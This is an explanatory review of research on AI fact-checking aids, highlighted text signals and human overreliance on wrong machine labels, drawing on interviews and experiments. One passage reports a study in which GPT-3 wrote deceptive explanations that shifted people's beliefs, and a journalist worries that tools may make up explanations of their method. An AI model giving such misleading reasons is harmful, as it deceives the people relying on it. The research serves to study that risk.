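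The survey measured adoption, not whether AI made fact-checks more accurate. It also found that 38.3% of organisations had cut full-time staff in 2025. Smaller teams benefit more from a tool that saves time, but they also have less time to check it for mistakes.

### What fact-checkers want a tool to explain

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professional fact-checkers by video in June and July 2024, for about an hour each. Three worked in Poland and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. They had two to 12 years of experience. The last two interviews produced no new themes, which suggests the researchers had covered the main ones, but ten people are too few to show how common each view is.

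Six of the ten used AI to find claims, and most had little interest in how it worked. They could try several tools, and a wrong suggestion did little harm. A Nigerian journalist had a theory that one tool picked out superlatives and sentences with figures. Word-level highlights would suit claim-finding well. If the tool coloured the words that raised a claim's score, he could test his theory and see which kinds of claim the tool was likely to miss.

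The interviewees wanted evidence from primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings, whereas automated systems more often rely on news articles or Wikipedia. Fact-checkers also wanted to know why a tool rated a document as relevant and which part of it mattered. Highlighting can show them that part, which they can then read in context. An American journalist said she would still click through to every source to check that it supported the AI's statement.

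Highlighted words give fact-checkers much less of what they need when a tool issues a verdict. Suppose a tool rates the Eastmoor fluoride claim false and highlights "doubled" in the story and "0.7 mg/l" in the laboratory report. If the highlights are faithful, they show which words affected the verdict, but not where the tool searched, why it trusted the report, or whether it missed a later correction. The interviewees wanted all of these steps laid out because they have to publish them. All ten stressed that readers should be able to repeat a fact-check, and some avoided paid tools because readers might not have access to them.

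Confidence percentages didn't help much either. One interviewee asked what the difference was between 65% and 74% confidence. A Polish fact-checker said a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, but he would value a reason, such as learning that a source's author had often had papers retracted.

Opinions differed on whether a tool's explanation must match how it actually worked. Three people wanted clues they could easily show to readers, even if the tool had not used those clues. The American journalist worried that a tool might make up an explanation of its method. Her concern seems more important for published work, because a made-up explanation could mislead the fact-checker and then the article's readers.

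Several interviewees also used software to detect AI-generated images, video or text, often running the same item through more than one tool. An Indian fact-checker said that when he was about 50% sure something was AI-generated, a high confidence rating from a tool made him more confident. That is reasonable if the tool's rating is based on different evidence from his own, but it adds little if both are based on the same cue, such as waxy-looking skin.

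Fact-checkers have had reason to be sceptical of automated tools. Warren and her co-authors cite an earlier evaluation in which journalists judged that a tool had classified only 59% of claims correctly, and that 58% of the evidence sentences it found were relevant. Newer models should do much better. However, the interviews can't show whether the explanations fact-checkers asked for would improve their work. In the group's later experiment with members of the public, participants considered the evidence the most useful information, much as the professionals did. But explaining why the machine was uncertain, as the Polish fact-checker had wanted, made no significant difference to how often participants followed the machine.

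### Highlighted signals in the Verification Assistant

The Verification Assistant brings many of these marks together in a web browser. It is part of a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, according to *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026). The user enters the address of an article or post, and the software extracts its text, images and links and sends them to separate services.

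It first looks for earlier fact-checks. One search uses only the first 100 characters of the text, as a stand-in for a headline. In the Eastmoor story, this would cover the fluoride claim, which is 96 characters long, but not the false sentence about the treatment plant. A second search compares more of the text. Another service warns the user if the website or social media account is on a list of unreliable sources.

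The assistant then shows five "credibility signals", each in its own tab:

| Signal | What the tool marks | F1 in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sentences that most influenced its choice of themes, such as health or security | 60 |
| Genre | Sentences that most influenced its choice between reporting, opinion and satire | 49 |
| Persuasion | Sentences containing any of 23 techniques | 24 |
| Subjectivity | Sentences expressing opinion or emotion | 78 (English) |
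| Machine authorship | Sentences graded from very likely human to very likely machine-written | 85 |

The F1 scores, here out of 100, come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to which signals are more reliable. The persuasion score, an average across techniques and languages, is low enough that users should expect many wrong or missing labels.

Highlights mean different things in different tabs. Under "Topic" and "Genre", they show where the model's attention concentrated, so a highlighted sentence may have nothing wrong with it. Under "Persuasion" and "Subjectivity", a highlight means the model detected that feature in the sentence. Users can move a slider to show more or fewer highlights, and the developers added pop-up explanations after people asked for clarification.

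None of the five signals compares a statement with evidence. The machine-authorship score is especially easy to misread, because who or what wrote a text doesn't determine whether it is accurate. Fact-checkers do have good reason to look for machine-made content, since according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. But even a perfect authorship test would miss the rest. The detector's results also date from 2023, so it may do worse on text from current models.

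Milner and colleagues evaluated the assistant in three ways. In a questionnaire at a fact-checking conference, 72 people gave the tool an average satisfaction rating of 3.56 out of 5, between "average" and "good". About 61% said they used it often or very often, so the sample may have favoured people who already liked it. In separate sessions, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers tried the tool on real content and discussed how its output affected their judgement. The team also analysed server logs.

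They did not measure whether people were more accurate with the highlights than without them. The logs contain 18,106 requests from 2025, or about 50 a day, so the figure of 140,000 users is for the whole extension, not this part of it. Nearly 31% of requests failed because the software could not extract the page, sometimes due to a wrong address. These failures may be a bigger problem for working journalists than the choice of colours.

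### Controlled tests rarely include professionals

Very few tests compare professionals' work with and without signals like these. The dashboard experiment split 27 journalists across three versions, and their accuracy barely changed. Most other controlled tests used members of the public.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people from Mechanical Turk to classify news extracts as politically left, centre or right. Like the assistant's genre and subjectivity signals, this task concerns how to interpret the extracts, not whether they are true. Each person read three short extracts about the same event and rated their confidence in each answer. They then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and answered again.

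The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a media-bias website, assigns to each publisher. The changes between the first and second answers were as follows:

| GPT-4o's label | Judgements | Matched the publisher's leaning before | Matched after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the publisher's leaning | 184 | 125 (68%) | 140 (76%) |
| Did not match | 188 | 48 (26%) | 33 (18%) |
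| All | 372 | 173 (47%) | 173 (47%) |

The model's help produced 15 more matches in one group of judgements and 15 fewer in the other, so the total stayed the same. A model whose labels matched more often would probably have raised the total. But participants' confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale whether or not the model's label matched, so they could not use their confidence to tell when it didn't.

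Longer explanations had more influence. People changed 37 of 186 answers after a three-point explanation, compared with 14 of 186 after a single sentence. Among those who had first disagreed with the model, 42% adopted its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the shorter one. GPT-4o had produced the two explanations separately, and its labels for eight of the 60 articles differed between them. The difference in switching remained significant without those articles.

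Wang and colleagues had no group that saw only the label and no group that reread the article without help. Their experiment therefore can't separate the explanation's effect from the label's, and some of the extra confidence may have come from a second reading. The publisher's leaning is also an imperfect measure of an article's leaning, since a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral report. Two trained researchers' judgments matched the publisher's leaning on 90% and 82% of the articles.

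Designers must also choose whether a tool gives a verdict at all. Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tested this choice in *Keep talking and nobody decides* with 99 people, mostly young adults, who judged social media posts with two chatbots. Both chatbots were based on GPT-3.5, an old model, and neither used highlights. One began by stating how likely the post was to contain misinformation, and the other only offered to help. People were right 82% of the time with the first and 76% with the second. The results don't separate correct opening statements from incorrect ones, and nobody judged posts without a chatbot.

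Professionals might respond differently, because they cannot publish a verdict based only on a chatbot's answer. A fact-checking organisation could test highlights during its normal work by switching them off for a random half of the articles its staff review. It could record how long each article took and which claims staff selected, then have a second person check the full text for missed claims. Most organisations in the 2026 survey had ten or fewer full-time employees, but even a small team could review hundreds of articles in a few months.

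## Why people follow wrong flags, and what reduces it

People often accepted a machine's wrong answers about hotel reviews, political claims and medical questions. Three explanations, each suggesting a different remedy, apply most directly to marks on a text: the mark directs attention, it sets a first impression, or following it saves effort.

### Attention, first impressions and effort

A coloured word stands out, so readers look at it sooner and for longer. In the Eastmoor story, someone who sees "furious" in red will examine the sentence about the council meeting and may start to doubt it, although it is true. If attention alone explains why people follow wrong flags, the effect should stay close to the marked words, and readers should tend to miss the false sentence about the treatment plant because nothing in it is highlighted.

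Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. A reader who first sees "85% likely to be false" should end up with a lower opinion of the whole story than one who reads the story first, so judging the story before seeing the verdict should protect people. A verdict of "false" should also make readers more suspicious of unmarked falsehoods, such as the sentence about the plant, while a verdict of "true" should make them less likely to notice those falsehoods.

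The third explanation is that verifying a flag takes effort. Checking the fluoride claim means finding the laboratory's report, whereas accepting a flag takes no time. If this explanation is right, people would follow wrong flags less often when checking is easier or a correct answer matters more to them. They would also miss unmarked falsehoods when they rely on the marks instead of reading the whole text, but less often if the text is short or a mistake would have serious consequences.

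Some of this behaviour may also be sensible. Someone who doesn't know the answer has good reason to follow a machine that is usually right, even though this will sometimes lead them wrong. Readers may also reason that the software has checked the whole text and found nothing wrong with the unmarked parts. Pennycook and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment on headlines. When only some false headlines carried warnings, people considered the other false ones more accurate than they otherwise would have. This is called the implied truth effect, and labelling some verified headlines as true reduced it. The same reasoning could apply to sentences within an article. The best direct evidence that people miss unmarked errors is still the experiment with prescription software, which involved doctors' screens rather than news pages.

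### Wrong labels on news stories

*User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (Tafur and Sarkar, 2023) tested both kinds of wrong label: true stories marked as fake and fake stories marked as real. Each of the 40 participants from Mechanical Turk judged 40 short news articles, half of them fake. Twenty of the articles carried a label from a simulated detector, and 14 of those labels (70%) were right.

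| Correct answers | No label | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 63.0% | 85.7% | 50.8% |
| True articles | 58.0% | 72.1% | 34.2% |
| All articles | 60.5% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

Labels raised overall accuracy from 60.5% to 68.0%, slightly below the 70% that people would have scored by copying the detector. Wrongly marking a true article as fake lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, compared with 12 for wrongly marking a fake article as real.

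Tafur and Sarkar report that people agreed with the detector 78.9% of the time when it was right and about 58% of the time when it was wrong. Without labels, people's answers would have matched a right verdict 60.5% of the time and a wrong one 39.5% of the time, which is the same gap of about 21 points. The gap therefore doesn't show that people could tell good labels from bad ones, since it would also appear if they had ignored the labels.

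The labels shifted people's answers by about the same amount whether the labels were right or wrong. A "fake" label raised the share of people answering "fake" by 23 points on fake articles and 24 points on true ones. A "real" label raised the share answering "real" by 14 points on true articles and 12 on fake ones. People seem to have added the label to their own judgment without checking one against the other. This calculation assumes that the articles with wrong labels were about as hard to judge as the rest, which is uncertain because only 12 articles had wrong labels.

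At these rates, labels would improve total accuracy as long as the detector was right more than about half the time. Tafur and Sarkar suggest that no warning is better than a wrong one. That is true of any single article, but a detector can't withhold only its wrong warnings. The benefit would be smaller on an ordinary news page, where most stories are true, because labels raised accuracy by less than three points on true articles and by 12 on fake ones.

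Every article in the labelled half carried a label, so this experiment can't show whether people miss falsehoods that a detector leaves unmarked. It also can't separate the three explanations, because all of them predict that people will sometimes follow a wrong label.

### A detection report and a student's mark

A more recent experiment, about who wrote a text rather than whether it was true, varied a machine's overall score and its highlights separately. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented AI detector, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. About half the teachers in each condition also saw four of the paper's sentences in red, which were conventional in style but contained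 no obvious mistakes.

| Detector's report | Mark out of 100 | Language (1–7) | Logical structure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% AI | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| 7% AI, red sentences | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 87% AI | 60.6 | 4.05 | 3.53 |
| 87% AI, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.89 |

Raising the score from 7% to 87% lowered the student's mark by about 13 points without red sentences and about 20 with them. The red sentences made no significant difference to the mark when the score was 7%, but lowered it by nine points when the score was 87%. Teachers who saw both the high score and the red sentences were also the most inclined to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how they had written the paper.

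Du and colleagues suggest that the percentage makes teachers suspicious and the red sentences then look like evidence for that suspicion. The results fit this explanation well, and they also give some support to the attention account, because red sentences beside a low score significantly lowered ratings for language but not for originality or logical structure. Beside a high score, they lowered all three, which looks more like a general bad impression. However, teachers answered the nine questions about quality so similarly that Du and colleagues treat differences between the three qualities as only descriptive.

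Anchoring could explain the lower marks, but so could a deliberate penalty for suspected cheating. A teacher who believes that a machine wrote an essay may give it less credit, especially for originality, and moving the report to the end might not change that. The lower rating for logical structure is harder to justify, since the argument was identical in every version.

The reports with red sentences also used different wording, which pointed teachers to passages that needed review, so colour alone may not have caused the effect. There was also no group without a report, so the low score may have raised marks as well as the high score lowering them. The effects are surprisingly large. With a score of 87%, the red sentences lowered the mark by nearly two standard deviations, whereas highlights on biased news articles changed readers' ratings by about a third of a standard deviation. The results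 come from a single essay, and only 16 of the teachers had used a detector before, so the study needs repeating with other texts and more experienced users.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If people make mistakes because the machine shapes their first impression, forming their own opinion first should help. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented criminal cases. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence in three cases. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third.

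Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its rating gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. The people who judged first then saw the rating too, and both groups confirmed or changed their answers. After this step, the share with the right answer was 43.2% among those who judged first and 34.2% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. So most of the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong rating.

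Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first, ten ended up with it, 32 with the right answer and, by subtraction, 32 with "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, which may be a reasonable response to a disagreement, but "medium" still counts as an error here.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI got three of them wrong. Again, people who judged first started closer to the right answer, by about ten points on a 0-to-100 scale. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of them were right on all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

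The drawbacks of judging before seeing the advice are unclear, because Agudo and colleagues do not report how long people took, or how often those who judged first accepted correct advice afterwards. Correct advice helped in the first experiment, where 63.2% of people who had seen it judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The second experiment found no significant difference, but the evidence in its cases was so clear that advice could add little.

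Other experiments have had better results. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Agudo and colleagues report that those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less and did better than those who saw the advice first. But the experiment's methods for making people think first also reduced reliance on correct advice, much as contrastive explanations reduced reliance on ChatGPT when it was correct.

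People may behave differently at work than in experiments. Officials in Catalonia who use software to predict whether prisoners will reoffend disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 17% of participants accepted the wrong rating. Someone who handles such cases every day and can confirm a rating with one click may have less patience for checking than a volunteer with three cases.

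### Making the machine's answer cheaper to check

Changing how much effort checking takes tests the third explanation more directly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies of 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

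Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the path without solving the maze.

On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced this overreliance. The estimated effect was 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion about 5.7 times as high without the path. Total accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so any increase in rejected good suggestions must have been smaller than the drop in accepted wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not separately report how often people rejected good suggestions, or how long people took.

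The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same path but were tedious to follow, and people given them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, with or without the path.

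These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend, but they don't show that highlighting words in a news story would have the same benefit. A path drawn through a maze shows everything a person needs to check the answer by eye, whereas highlighting "shocking" in red gives a reader no way to check whether the fluoride level doubled. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted phrases usually give only partial information about a model's reasoning. In the Eastmoor story, quoting the laboratory's two readings next to the claim would be closer to the maze path.

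Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried the idea on text in two earlier studies. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a model, and some saw the model's answer highlighted in the passage. The researchers stopped both studies early because the highlights seemed to have no large effect. They suspect that the task was too easy, since many participants without highlights said they had just skimmed or searched for the relevant words. This is plausible, but almost any failure can fit the effort account if researchers assume afterwards that the explanation didn't save enough work. They could test the account better by measuring how long checking takes with and without the highlights, and predicting the result in advance.

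An explanation that is quick to read may still take a long time to check. People who read only ChatGPT's explanations took less time than those who read the Wikipedia passages, but they had nothing to check the explanations against.

### Explaining how the warning system works

Platforms could also tell people how their warnings are produced. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, another saw a warning on every false headline, and a third saw the same warnings with a description of the system that supposedly produced them by combining ordinary people's ratings with machine learning.

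Without warnings, people were 0.27 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Plain warnings widened this gap to 0.40 points, and warnings with the description widened it to 0.48. Both improvements over no warning were statistically significant, but the extra 0.08 from the description was not. The description also didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the warnings.

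The separate estimates for true and false headlines suggest a possible side effect. Both kinds of warning reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 0.16 points, so the description had no further effect on those. Its small extra gain came from true headlines, which people became slightly more willing to share. If that difference is real, people may again be taking a missing warning as a sign of truth, which would help falsehoods spread when a real detector missed them.

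Because the warnings were never wrong, the experiment can't show whether understanding the system helps people reject wrong warnings. Epstein and colleagues also didn't record how long people took. Some participants in both warning groups later said they had seen no warnings, so even fewer people would probably notice a description under each headline on a busy news feed. The tutorials for hotel reviews worked better, but they gave people practice with examples.

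### When the reasons themselves mislead

Explanations can protect people only if people can tell when one is wrong, as they could with the path through the wall. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that were much harder to check. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's feedback, and could then change their rating.

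The feedback was sometimes wrong. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason. The researchers had GPT-3 write reasons why each statement was true and reasons why it was false, then selected the more coherent ones. GPT-3 is much older and weaker than the models of late 2026.

Wrong verdicts on news headlines were more persuasive when they came with a misleading reason. The verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, and both increases were statistically significant.

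People did notice some bad logic. For false headlines, a misleading reason was 0.35 points less convincing if it wouldn't have supported the verdict even if it were true. The difference was not significant for true headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and those who said they knew a lot about the topic were more likely to believe false headlines after reading a misleading reason. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing reason may have made them feel better informed.

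Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty or emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that people who already leaned towards the right answer could move only a little further towards it after an honest explanation, but could move much further away from it after a misleading one.

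Two of the three explanations fit this experiment poorly. Participants gave their own rating before seeing the feedback, which should have helped if anchoring on the machine's answer were the main problem. The slider also started at their earlier rating, so leaving it alone took the least effort, yet many moved it. They seem to have treated the verdict and the reason given for it as new information about a subject they were unsure of.

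### Which explanation fits best

The effort account has the best support. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much work checking took and how much a correct answer was rewarded, and both affected overreliance as predicted. But effort can't be the only cause, since Danry and colleagues' participants took the trouble to change their answers. Most likely, people treat a machine's verdict as evidence and look for mistakes in it only when this is easy or important enough.

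Anchoring may explain part of the teachers' behaviour, but people who formed their own opinion first were still swayed by wrong advice. Attention is the least tested explanation, because none of these experiments tracked where people looked. Attention alone also doesn't explain why random heatmaps made people accept more verdicts on hotel reviews.

None of these six experiments used highlighted news text. Two put warnings or labels on whole news items, one gave feedback on headlines, and the others used a student essay, criminal cases and mazes. They don't show whether judging first, or seeing a quotation beside each mark, would help someone reading a highlighted article. They also didn't test whether readers miss a false sentence because the sentences around it are marked. Researchers could test both with stories like the one about Eastmoor. Some readers would see no highlights, and others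 would see highlights that skip the sentence about the treatment plant. The record of the plant's sale would be either on the page or behind a link.
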